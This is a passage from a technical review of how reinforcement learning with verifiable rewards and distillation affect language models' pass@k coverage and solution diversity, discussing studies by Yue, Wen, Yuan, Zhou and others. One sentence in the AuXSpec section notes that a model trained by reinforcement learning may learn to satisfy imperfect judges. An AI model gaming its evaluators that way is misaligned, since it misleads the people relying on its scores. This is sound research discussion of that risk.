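The trained model's samples are less random than the base model's, but this accounts for at most part of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9, which roughly doubled the trained model's entropy, from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

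They also tried adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Pass@1 was about the same as without it, and pass@128 was much lower. In theory, a penalised optimum preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded solutions, but a penalty this weak may have little influence on the outcome of a run of a few hundred steps. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about stronger penalties. Raising the number of rollouts from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, but that run stopped after 220 steps, before pass@1 had converged, and the shorter training may explain some of the benefit.

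### Did the trained models learn anything new?

Yue and colleagues go beyond reporting pass@k curves and argue, from three kinds of evidence, that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model.

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one 20. Both solved 19 of the same problems, so the trained model failed on four that the starting model had solved and solved one that it had not.

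These overlaps show that RLVR added few problems to the solvable set, but not that the two models solved the shared problems in the same way.

The perplexity test addresses this more directly. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log P(each token | the tokens before it))

where T is the number of tokens. A low value means that the model gives each token a high probability on average. Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems, sampled 16 answers to each from the base and the trained model, and computed the perplexity of all of them under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range that the base model's own answers covered. They looked like things the base model would readily write.

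The test covers only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide the change it is meant to find. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 999 of them a probability of 0.9. The remaining token introduces the key idea, and the base model gives it a probability of one in a million. The trace's perplexity is 1.13, compared with 1.11 if the key token were as likely as the rest, so it would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never write this trace. The test therefore rules out a wholesale change in how the model writes, but not a few new decisions at crucial points.

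The third kind of evidence concerns lucky guesses, which pass@k counts as solutions. Yue and colleagues read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound trace for five of six problems, with a seventh too ambiguous to judge, and the trained model for four of six.

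Judging whether a trace is sound is harder than these counts suggest. As an example of correct reasoning by the base model, Yue and colleagues print a trace for an AIME problem about 900 residents who own various combinations of four items. The trace uses a suitable method, inclusion–exclusion, but makes two errors in its last calculation. It adds up the ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracts 805 for the overlaps instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. A reader checking whether the model knows a method would probably accept this trace, but one checking whether it can carry the method out would not.

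### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from this difficulty in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. The formula is the usual pass@k estimator, except that it counts only correct answers that also have sound reasoning.

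AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being correct at least once. A language model's wrong answers aren't uniformly random, but the calculation shows that when k is large in pass@k, one correct answer may be weak evidence that the model can solve the problem.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. There were too many traces to read by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to judge each one several times. They reported the results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable.

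With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model led at every K up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorised because they came out after its training data ends. The benefit of training was less clear on MATH500 and AMC23, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too different from DAPO's training problems, which were mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

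They also offer a theorem to explain why rewarding answers could improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time, and 30% of a model's traces are sound. The average reward is then 0.41. In a large GRPO group, sound traces have an average advantage of about +1.0 and flawed ones about −0.43. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though nobody checks the reasoning itself. The argument holds whenever sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to give the right answer. But it treats all sound traces as a single class, so it doesn't rule out a model learning only one sound way to reason.

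When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO recipe, the trained model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flawed reasoning behind a substantial share of those correct answers.

This weakens the original finding on AIME, because some of the base model's apparent coverage there depends on what counts as a solution. But the judge may accept flawed reasoning more readily when it is written in the explicit, carefully checked style that reinforcement learning encourages. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts on the hardest problems by hand and found it reliable, but that doesn't exclude a modest bias across thousands of traces.

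Guessing also can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues observed. They had already tried to remove guessable problems from AIME 2024 by asking the base model for answers without reasoning. They dropped any problem it got right at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The pass@k curves for the remaining 18 problems followed a similar pattern to those for all 30. So did the curves for the programming benchmarks, where luck plays almost no part.

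### Gains that losses conceal

Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve some new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that this happens in ordinary RLVR.

If a model solves a problem with probability 0.1% per attempt, its pass@256 on that problem is 23%. Raising the probability to 0.2% lifts pass@256 to 40%. But if the model already succeeds 12.5% of the time, the estimated rate when one of 8 rollouts succeeds, pass@256 is so close to 100% that further improvement has no visible effect on it. Yuan and colleagues therefore call almost any update on a problem with at least one successful rollout "overtraining" with respect to pass@256. Such an update concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours without extending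 what it can solve.

One success in eight is weaker evidence than this suggests. A problem the model solves 0.3% of the time will produce at least one success in about 2% of groups, and its pass@256 is only 54%. In a large set of hard problems, some successes will come from such problems, and reinforcing them could extend coverage. The main point still holds for most problems, because most successes come from problems the model solves fairly often.

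Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. By the end, the model solved 64% of the problems in at least seven of eight rollouts, up from 16%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yue and colleagues' runs showed much the same pattern.

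They then followed the problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all 256, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in a second set of 256 without any training. Chance also affects the losses, since the base model had barely solved some of the problems that were lost.

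The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues varied the training problems. When they trained only on problems where all 8 rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. When they trained only on problems with more successes, pass@256 tended to fall, and it fell further when the training problems were easier. This is causal evidence that updates on problems the model can already solve reduce pass@256.

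Whether the gain represents new reasoning is less clear. Standard GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout in a group fails, so Yuan and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and omitted GRPO's normalisation. Training on these groups only lowers the probability of wrong answers, which makes other outputs more likely. Those may include correct solutions that the base model could already produce but very rarely did. The model could then solve more problems in 256 attempts without having learned a new method.

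A training method based on this analysis weights each problem by how much it could still contribute to pass@k. Its pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks tested. On OlympiadBench, both had a pass@256 of 78.5%, but the method's pass@1 was 37.1%, 2.5 points below GRPO's. Stopping an existing method after five passes instead of 20 also recovered much of the lost coverage on OlympiadBench, with a similar drop in accuracy.

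### Where the losses fall

If GRPO learns from a problem only when a rollout succeeds, training should be most likely to reduce a model's ability to solve problems that the base model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with 3,000 problems sorted by how often the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved them. "Boundary" problems are those it solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. A base model often solves such a problem within 256 attempts but seldom within eight.

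If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Updates on easier problems still change the parameters that all problems share, so the rare correct solution can become even rarer before training reinforces it.

Zhou reports that GRPO lowered pass@256 on the boundary problems by an average of 39 points across three training runs. Each trained model failed to solve an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved. The trained models also solved almost none of the problems that the base model essentially never solved.

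Zhou then changed the training to protect these problems. The method samples eight answers to each problem from the untouched base model. If all eight are wrong, it replaces the GRPO update with a penalty for departing from the base model on that problem. With this base anchoring, the average number of lost boundary problems fell to 91. On the Omni-MATH test set, pass@1 was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for GRPO, and pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the base model.

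Zhou also tried three alternatives to anchoring, running each once, and they did less well. A KL penalty on every problem raised pass@256 to 70.3% but lowered pass@1 to 23.8%. Protecting a random 70% of problems, about the share that anchoring protects, gave a pass@256 of 69.7% and a pass@1 of 22.4%. Stopping GRPO at step 300 instead of 1,000 left pass@1 unchanged at 25.0% and gave a pass@256 of 70.2%, which fits the overtraining account.

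These numbers may be unreliable. Zhou reports that GRPO lost 201 problems across all categories but 654 from the boundary category alone, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match, to the decimal, those that Yue and colleagues published for k = 1 and k = 256 on both benchmarks. Zhou describes the scores as direct measurements from runs with different training settings, but a separately trained model would be very unlikely to produce an exact match. The mechanism is plausible and agrees with the theory, but the size of the effect needs independent replication.

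Zhou's remedy also seems opposed to the one in the overtraining study, where Yuan and colleagues increase coverage by training only on problems with no successes. Zhou increases it by exempting a similar group of problems from reward-based training. The two are compatible if updates on easy problems harm performance on hard ones through shared parameters. Removing those updates would prevent the harm, and anchoring the hard problems would counteract it. In theory, too, a crossover requires this kind of interference between problems.

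### When coverage grows

Some researchers report that reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its starting model can't. The best-known early example is *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, which studied unusually long training. They suspected that earlier experiments had kept to a single domain, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could explore. Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* reported new reasoning patterns after training but also a loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. The gains in what the model could solve were greatest where the starting model was weak.

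Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a much clearer case in *AUXSPEC*. Their models write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. A specification for a sorting program would state that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. The models write these in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A specification counts as correct if it compiles, passes a set of tests and is judged correct by several language models.

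Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 on about 19,500 examples and then applied reinforcement learning (RL), which raised pass@1 on 300 test problems from 18.7% to 65.7%. The RL model scored higher than the fine-tuned model at every k they measured. At k = 256, it solved 96.3% of the problems, and the fine-tuned model solved 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. With only eight attempts per problem, the RL model solved 88.2%, more than the fine-tuned model solved with 256.

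The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256. The fine-tuned model might have narrowed it further with thousands of samples, but the trained model had only 11 problems left to solve at k = 256, so there was little room for a crossover of the kind seen in mathematics.

The reward may be part of the reason. In 37% of the groups for specification tasks, no rollout passed, so rewarding only fully correct outputs would have given no signal. Wang and colleagues instead gave partial credit based on the first check an output failed, which produced score differences that the model could learn from in 88% of those groups. This largely removes the blind spot that Zhou blames for the loss of boundary problems.

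Judges can be wrong, and a model trained with reinforcement learning may learn to satisfy them. Wang and colleagues had experts review 100 of the accepted outputs, and 90 were correct. An error rate of about 10% would make the totals somewhat uncertain, but mistaken acceptances are unlikely to explain a result of 33 to 1 unless they strongly favoured the trained model.

One reason to be careful about what "expansion" means here is that much of the improvement lay in writing valid Lean. The share of rollouts that failed to compile dropped from 49.0% early in training to 15.5% at the end. A model that understands a problem but makes a syntax error in every attempt will fail at any k, and fixing the error doesn't require a new way of thinking about the problem.

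The other is that fine-tuning had weakened the starting model. It lowered the original model's score on AIME 2025 from 84.1% to 31.0%, and reinforcement learning raised the score back to 69.3%. Some of the coverage gained on specifications could likewise be ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. The comparison at k = 256 doesn't show whether this is so, because it leaves out the original Qwen3.8, whose pass@4 on the specification task was 14.3%.

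### What could explain the split

The starting model is the most obvious difference. Qwen2.5 already solved more than two thirds of the Omni-MATH test problems within 256 attempts, so it had many rare solutions to lose. It had probably also seen a lot of similar mathematics before reinforcement learning. The AuXSpec model was learning an unfamiliar format in which it usually failed, so training could turn many near misses into successes.

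The task also affects the comparison. A whole-number answer can be right by accident, which favours the model with more varied guesses at large k. Checks on specifications and programs are stricter, but Yue and colleagues found crossovers in programming too, so strict checking doesn't guarantee that a trained model stays ahead.

Coverage fell with longer training in the studies by Yue and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues, while ProRL argues that earlier runs were too short. The number of times a model returns to the same problems may explain the difference. With batches of 128 problems, Yue and colleagues' 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over their 2,000 training problems, and Yuan and colleagues made 20 passes over theirs. Wang and colleagues made a single pass over 13,637 tasks. Long training on fresh and varied problems may have a very different effect from long training on a small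 set that the model has mostly mastered.

AuXSpec differs from the mathematics experiments in starting model, task, reward and number of passes, so its result can't show which of these was decisive. A useful experiment would train one model on the same total number of problems, once with many repetitions and once with none, and compare the curves at large k.

None of this would show how many strategies a model has for each problem. If the model no longer solves a problem in the sampled attempts, it may have lost a method, or the same method may now succeed only once in 2,000 attempts instead of once in 100. A newly solved problem may reflect a new idea or better syntax. Coverage can also grow while one kind of solution nearly vanishes. In AuXSpec, some correct specifications list candidate answers and pick out the right ones instead of stating directly what makes an answer right. Wang and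 colleagues deliberately gave these only partial credit, and their share of otherwise acceptable specifications fell from 17.0% to 2.8% during training, while the model learned to solve problems that its starting version had failed in 256 attempts.

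## What distillation does to a student's range of reasoning

In theory, distillation can widen or narrow a student's range of reasoning. The apparent effect depends on the comparison, because a student can solve more problems than its base model and still reason in fewer ways than its teacher.

### Students that overtake their base models

Yue and colleagues found that RLVR models fall behind their base models at large k, but they saw no such crossover after distillation. They compared the student DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The student's pass@k was clearly higher at every k they tested, and they conclude that it had learned new reasoning patterns from R1. But R1's traces also contain a great deal of mathematics, some of which the base model may not have known.

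Kim and colleagues tried to separate reasoning patterns from knowledge. They used three 1.5-billion-parameter models: the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepSeek's distilled version of it, and a "reasoning-only" student they trained themselves. To train this student, they sampled 256 answers from the base model to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and dropped the problems it never solved. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, then wrote eight solutions to each remaining problem, and the student learned from up to four correct ones per problem. Because the base model could already solve all of these problems, Kim and colleagues reasoned that these solutions could teach it a better way of working but no new knowledge.

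Both students were more accurate than the base model with a single attempt. As the number of attempts grew, DeepSeek's student stayed ahead, but the base model caught up with the reasoning-only student and then overtook it. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's student had a pass@256 of 70.0% (21 problems), compared with 56.7% (17 problems) for the base model. The base model solved no additional problems when given 512 attempts. DeepSeek's student led despite its lower sampling temperature (0.6 against 0.9), which would normally be a disadvantage with many attempts.

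The hardest problems show a similar split. MATH500, the test set, contained 18 problems that the base model solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. The reasoning-only student never solved 7 of them in its own 256 attempts, while DeepSeek's student never solved 2 and an RLVR-trained version of the base model never solved 3. If the 18 problems were spread evenly between one and four successes, a model would miss two or three of them by chance, and only the reasoning-only student clearly missed more than that.

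Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends coverage only when it introduces new knowledge. But their experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of knowledge, because the two students differed in three other ways, any of which could have affected coverage. DeepSeek's student was trained on about 800,000 examples, and the reasoning-only student on at most 30,000. They had different teachers, and the reasoning-only student's training data included none of the problems that were hardest for the base model.

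The filter also removed problems that the base model could not solve, but it could still leave in solutions that used unfamiliar methods. If the base model could solve a problem only by algebra, that problem would stay in the training set, and QwQ-32B might then supply a geometric solution. The reasoning-only student could therefore have learned new strategies without becoming able to solve any new problems, and pass@k would not have measured the change.

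In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used a teacher that had not been distilled from a larger model. They fine-tuned the base model on correct answers from its own RLVR-trained version, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 62.6% to 74.2%, close to the RLVR model's 74.8%. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers raised accuracy to only 63.4%. A student can therefore acquire most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning gave its teacher. It might also acquire the reduced coverage, but Kim and colleagues report only accuracy for these students.

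### Skills, facts and problems out of reach

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the traces and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at each position, so the student receives guidance on its own mistakes as well as on correct solutions. Tang and Yang (2026) used this method in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* to separate skill from knowledge more strictly than MATH problems allow.

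Their "facts" are 25 tables that each map every pair of digits to another digit. The entries are random, so a model can only memorise them. Their "skill" is combining several lookups in the right order. In a chain, each lookup uses the result of the previous one. In a tree, the model must work out separate branches and keep the results until it can combine them. The starting student knew 20 of the tables and could follow chains, but it failed on almost all trees. One teacher had also learned trees, and another had learned the five missing tables.

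Students of the tree teacher solved an average of 79.1% of problems, over four models, on tree shapes that neither they nor the teacher had trained on. With 32 attempts, they solved 88.1%. Students of the other teacher answered only 13.1% of single lookups in the missing tables, and 15.7% with 32 attempts.

Coverage thus grew greatly without any new facts, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. The choice of training problems may explain the difference. The reasoning-only student practised on problems that its base model could already solve, while Tang and Yang's students practised on trees that they had almost never solved. One of the four, Qwen3-4B, started with a pass@32 of 1.45% on the tree shapes used in training. Both experiments fit the simpler idea that distillation extends coverage when a teacher demonstrates or guides solutions to problems the student could not otherwise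 solve, whether the student lacks a fact or a procedure.

The failure to learn facts came mostly from the direction of the KL divergence. On-policy distillation normally uses the reverse direction, which weights errors by the student's probabilities, so a student that gives the correct digit almost no probability receives almost no penalty for leaving it out. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward direction, accuracy on the missing tables rose from 11% to 54% in Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% in Gemma-2-2B. Whether the student or the teacher had written the traces made little difference. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also uses the forward direction, so "not new knowledge" should not be extended to students like DeepSeek's.

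The gains were smaller on real mathematics. A student distilled from a teacher trained on competition problems solved 48 of 201 new problems with one attempt each, up from 35 before distillation. But a student distilled from a teacher trained on recent news and other facts also improved, solving 39, so some of the gain may not come from the teacher's mathematical training.

Published results on coverage after on-policy distillation conflict as well. Tang and Yang cite the Qwen3 technical report, in which this kind of distillation raised pass@64 in mathematics, while reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint left it unchanged. They also cite two studies from 2026 in which the model before distillation could match or beat the distilled one when both had enough attempts. Tang and Yang's own tree problems can't show whether students use more strategies, because the training solutions always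 work through a tree in the same order.

### Coverage lost through repetition

Prolonged fine-tuning on correct solutions can also reduce coverage, as Dang, Baek and colleagues found in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over 30,000 solutions to rephrased school and competition problems. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. These results compare early and late checkpoints of the same run, so a late checkpoint that has lost coverage may still have higher coverage than the model before fine-tuning.

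The solutions came from MetaMath, a 2023 collection, so they were not traces from a reasoning model such as R1. The result is therefore more about supervised fine-tuning in general than about distillation from such a model.

Dang and colleagues sampled 100 traces for each GSM8K test problem from successive Gemma checkpoints. As training progressed, the traces contained fewer distinct final answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and their text embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning) became more alike. Of these measures, the sequence of operations comes closest to a solution strategy, because rewording a solution doesn't change it. But the samples included wrong solutions, so some of the lost variety is errors the model no longer makes.

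Pass@k falls in this situation because success becomes more uneven across problems. Suppose one model solves every problem 60% of the time, while another always solves six problems in ten and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 60%, but at k = 4 the first reaches 97% and the second stays at 60%. Dang and colleagues derive an upper bound on pass@k from the average error rate and the variance of the success rate between problems. For two attempts the bound is exact:

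pass@2 = 1 − (average error rate)² − variance of the success rate

This gives 84% for the even model and 60% for the uneven one. A model that settles on one final answer per problem, right or wrong, moves towards the uneven case, though it could still use several methods to reach that answer.

The effect was milder in a model trained on R1's traces. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes over OpenThoughts-114k, a set of mathematics, science and coding questions with solutions by R1, and tested it on AIME 2024. Pass@1 grew steadily. Pass@16 and pass@32 grew more slowly after the early passes but did not drop, although the model's final answers became less varied. This run also used a larger model, broader data and half as many passes, so we can't attribute the difference to R1's long traces. DeepSeek trained its students for only two or three passes, which may have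 helped protect their coverage.

Lost coverage may be hard to regain by further training. According to the related workshop paper *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, pass@k did not recover when reinforcement learning or self-improvement followed the fine-tuning. Dang and colleagues restored it almost completely by averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint.

### What a student may miss of its teacher's range

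A student can be much better than its base model and still lack much of what its teacher can do. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *RLKD*, argue that fine-tuning on written traces causes this gap. In their account, a reasoning model repeatedly chooses one of several sub-problems and then solves it, but a trace records only the choices the teacher made. A student that learns to reproduce the trace therefore follows a fixed path, whereas its teacher, R1, could have made different choices at many points.

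This plausibly describes a student that memorises one trace per problem. It is less convincing as a general limit of fine-tuning, because a student that generalises across similar problems could still learn more than one way to start a solution. Any rigidity may therefore come from too few traces or too much repetition, and adding traces might fix it.

Xu and colleagues instead propose rewarding the student for matching the teacher's reasoning step by step. A language model breaks each trace into steps and records each step's sub-problem, the reason for choosing it and its answer. Another model compares the student's steps with the teacher's in order. A step earns one point if the reason matches. The point is halved if the sub-problem differs, and halved again if the answer does. Scoring stops at the first step where the reason doesn't match. The total, combined with a reward for a correct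 final answer, serves as the reward in GRPO.

This reward seems ill-suited to restoring the teacher's other branches. Suppose that, in the earlier problem of two numbers that add up to 4, R1's recorded trace begins by substituting 4 − x for y. A student that begins by drawing a line in the plane would probably fail to match the trace at the first step and score nothing for structure, although both solutions are correct. Unless the student's work is compared with several different traces, it is rewarded for following the branch that R1 happened to take. Xu and colleagues report better results than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, with only 0.1% of the training data. This shows that the student learns efficiently, but it could get those results with a single method per problem.

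### When the teacher is a copy of the student

Self-distillation has no stronger model to learn from, so the teacher's advantage must come from extra information. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a version where this information is a correct solution. The model samples several answers to a problem, and a program checks them. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, sees the problem and one of the correct answers, called the demonstration. At each token of the student's rollouts, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

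Unlike in GRPO, a correct rollout here is reinforced more strongly if it resembles the demonstration. Demonstrations are more likely to use the model's most common method, because most of its correct answers do.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues make this precise for a teacher that stays fixed at the base model π₀. If β is the strength of a KL penalty for leaving the base model, the best policy for the student is

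π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(average of i(y; d) / (1 + β)) / Z

The average is over demonstrations d, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and i(y; d) = log(π₀(y | d) / π₀(y)) measures how much conditioning the model on d changes the log-probability of solution y. This has the same form as the exponential tilt for reinforcement learning, with resemblance to the demonstrations in place of the reward. If two correct solutions have equal rewards, the reward cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities, but a difference in resemblance still changes that ratio.

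Consider again a base model that solves a problem by strategy A 20% of the time and by strategy B 5% of the time. Four out of five demonstrations will show A. Suppose that a teacher shown A assigns 80% probability to A, 2% to B and 18% to wrong answers, and that a teacher shown B assigns 8% to A, 74% to B and 18% to wrong answers. Without a KL penalty, the optimum is about 70% A, 6% B and 25% wrong answers. The ratio of A to B rises from 4:1 to about 12:1, whereas the reward-based tilt would have kept it at 4:1. A KL penalty with β = 1 limits the rise to about 7:1.

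The formula doesn't always predict narrowing. If half of the demonstrations in this example showed B, the ratio would fall to about 2:1, which is more balanced than in the base model. Under the theorem, self-distillation therefore amplifies a model's preferences when the demonstrations share them.

In practice the teacher changes along with the student, which can strengthen the loop. Nicolicioiu and colleagues simulated this with 100 possible actions, where two separate groups of actions earned the same reward. GRPO with a KL penalty kept both groups, while self-distillation collapsed onto the group that the starting policy slightly favoured, however strong the penalty was.

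They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs in which the strategies are easy to count. Several chains of named nodes lead away from a starting point, such as a chain of birds and a chain of fruits. Two chains end at the target, and some routes in the training graphs are shorter than others. A model can do well by always taking the easy route. The self-distilled model had good accuracy with one attempt, but further attempts solved few additional graphs. Over 64 attempts, it also visited fewer kinds of node than models trained with GRPO, though those models also showed little variety unless they received a bonus for it.

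The self-distilled model solved essentially none of a harder set of graphs, in which a missing link blocked the way to one of the two targets. A program can identify the route without judging wording, so this is stronger evidence of lost strategies than a flat pass@k curve. However, choosing between a handful of visible routes is much simpler than choosing a method for a mathematical proof.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues used demonstrations from other models with different levels of variety, but every student ended up with a narrow range of routes, even when the demonstrations were more varied. The formula alone does not explain this, since balanced demonstrations should favour balance. Other features of the training, such as a teacher that drifts with the student, may be responsible.

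The method was also tested on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. The averages over the four subjects were as follows.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: pass@1 / pass@16 | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct: pass@1 / pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9 / 83.6 | 62.0 / 84.0 |
| Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7 / 78.7 | 69.1 / 75.5 |
| Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4 / 78.5 | 68.7 / 75.3 |

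Self-distillation scores higher than GRPO with one attempt but lower with 16. Using three demonstrations, each given to a separate copy of the teacher, did not improve pass@16 over using one. But pass@16 is a weak measure for multiple-choice questions. With four options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time, so a model can score well just by changing its answer often. In biology, the Olmo model trained with GRPO went from 50.2% with one attempt to 80.9% with 16, while the self-distilled model went only from 53.4% to 56.4%. The GRPO model clearly varied its answers more, but it may not have been able to reach the right answer in more ways.

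Token entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, was a misleading guide to how varied the answers to these questions were. It was higher in the self-distilled models than in those trained with GRPO, even though the self-distilled models gave less varied answers.

These comparisons are all with GRPO, so they don't show that self-distillation is narrower than distillation from a stronger teacher, or that it leaves a model with fewer strategies than it started with. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also limit their claim to demonstrations. A teacher that sees an error message from the student's program might behave differently, because the message relates to the method the student chose.

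### Varied traces, similar answers

Two studies that compare checkpoints before and after training seem to reach opposite conclusions about distillation. Matsutani and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 outputs per problem and grouped similar ones. Distillation increased the number of distinct correct traces, while reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct traces. Karouzos and colleagues (2026) followed three lines of the open Olmo 3 model family. One line, distilled from two teachers, lost 62% of its semantic diversity during fine-tuning, and another, fine-tuned on broader data, lost 38%. The third, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept 93%.

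Much of the disagreement could come from what each group measured. Matsutani and colleagues compared whole outputs by the characters they shared. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces and compared embeddings of the final answers. A distilled model may try geometry in one trace and calculus in another, then present the result in the same form both times. Both studies could be right about such a model, because its traces would vary while its answers would be nearly identical.

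Neither measure counts strategies. Character overlap might put two wordings of the same substitution into separate groups. Embeddings are less sensitive to wording, but a final answer may not mention the method. A geometric and an algebraic solution can both end with "the smallest value is 8".

Trace length also complicates the use of character overlap. Distillation from a reasoning model usually makes outputs much longer. Longer traces have more places where two attempts can diverge, which tends to create new groups, but they also share more common words and phrases, which raises their overlap. Length could therefore raise or lower the number of groups, so finding more groups after distillation is good evidence of new methods only if the comparison holds length constant.

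The number of distinct correct traces also depends on accuracy. If a base model gets 10 of its 256 samples right, it can have at most 10 distinct correct traces. A student with 200 correct samples could have 20 distinct traces among them and still be more repetitive than the base model. Strategy coverage avoids this problem by using a fixed number of correct samples.

For final answers, by contrast, higher accuracy lowers measured diversity. Suppose that any two correct answers differ in meaning by 0.1 on some scale, and that any pair with at least one wrong answer differs by 0.5. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, the average distance falls from 0.46 to 0.24. Diversity drops by almost half, although the correct answers are as varied as before. The 62% loss in the distilled Olmo line therefore has to be divided into the part due to fewer errors and the part due to less variety among correct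 answers. Only the second part would be the kind of narrowing at issue here.

The gap between 62% and 38% also can't be attributed to the number of teachers alone, because the two sets of fine-tuning data differ in other ways, including the range of material they cover. A broad mixture of tasks could preserve variety even if a single teacher had written all the traces. Isolating the effect of the teachers would require keeping the prompts and the number of traces the same and changing only the models that wrote them.

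The 93% figure for reinforcement learning is also compatible with the loss of strategies in other RLVR experiments. A model trained directly from its base may still phrase its final answers much as before, even as its reasoning comes to rely on fewer methods.

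## Counting solution strategies directly

Counting strategies requires a rule for deciding when two correct solutions use the same method. To apply such a rule, researchers have either had a language model judge the solutions and checked its judgments against people's, or used tasks simple enough for a program to sort the solutions.

### Why wording is a poor guide

Lee and colleagues identify two problems with text-based measures in mathematics. The first is that correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text even when their methods differ, because they restate the same conditions, use the same symbols and present the answer in the same form. On a typical problem, the average word in a correct solution appeared in about 61% of all the correct solutions. Two standard measures, one based on pairs of adjacent words and the other on embeddings, were much worse at telling methods apart when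 this overlap was above the median.

Paraphrase causes the opposite error. Lee and colleagues reworded solutions without changing the method, such as by rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. Small changes like this were enough to make two solutions with the same method score as more different than two with different methods. In one example from real model outputs, two solutions use the discriminant of a quadratic but differ in their algebra, while a third uses another idea in notation close to the second's. Both measures rated the two discriminant solutions as more different from each other than the second and third were.

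Measures designed for mathematics had similar trouble. Lee and colleagues tested one that computes the share of unique equations and another that splits solutions into steps before comparing embeddings. They applied each measure to two equally large sets of solutions and checked whether the set with more methods scored higher. The measures did well when one set contained a single method, but much worse when the sets contained two and three methods, or three and four. They could therefore miss a model's drop from three methods to two.

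### A judge checked against people

Lee and colleagues count two solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in any one of three respects: tools (algebra or geometry), setup (defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly) or viewpoint (placing a figure on coordinate axes or reasoning from the figure itself).

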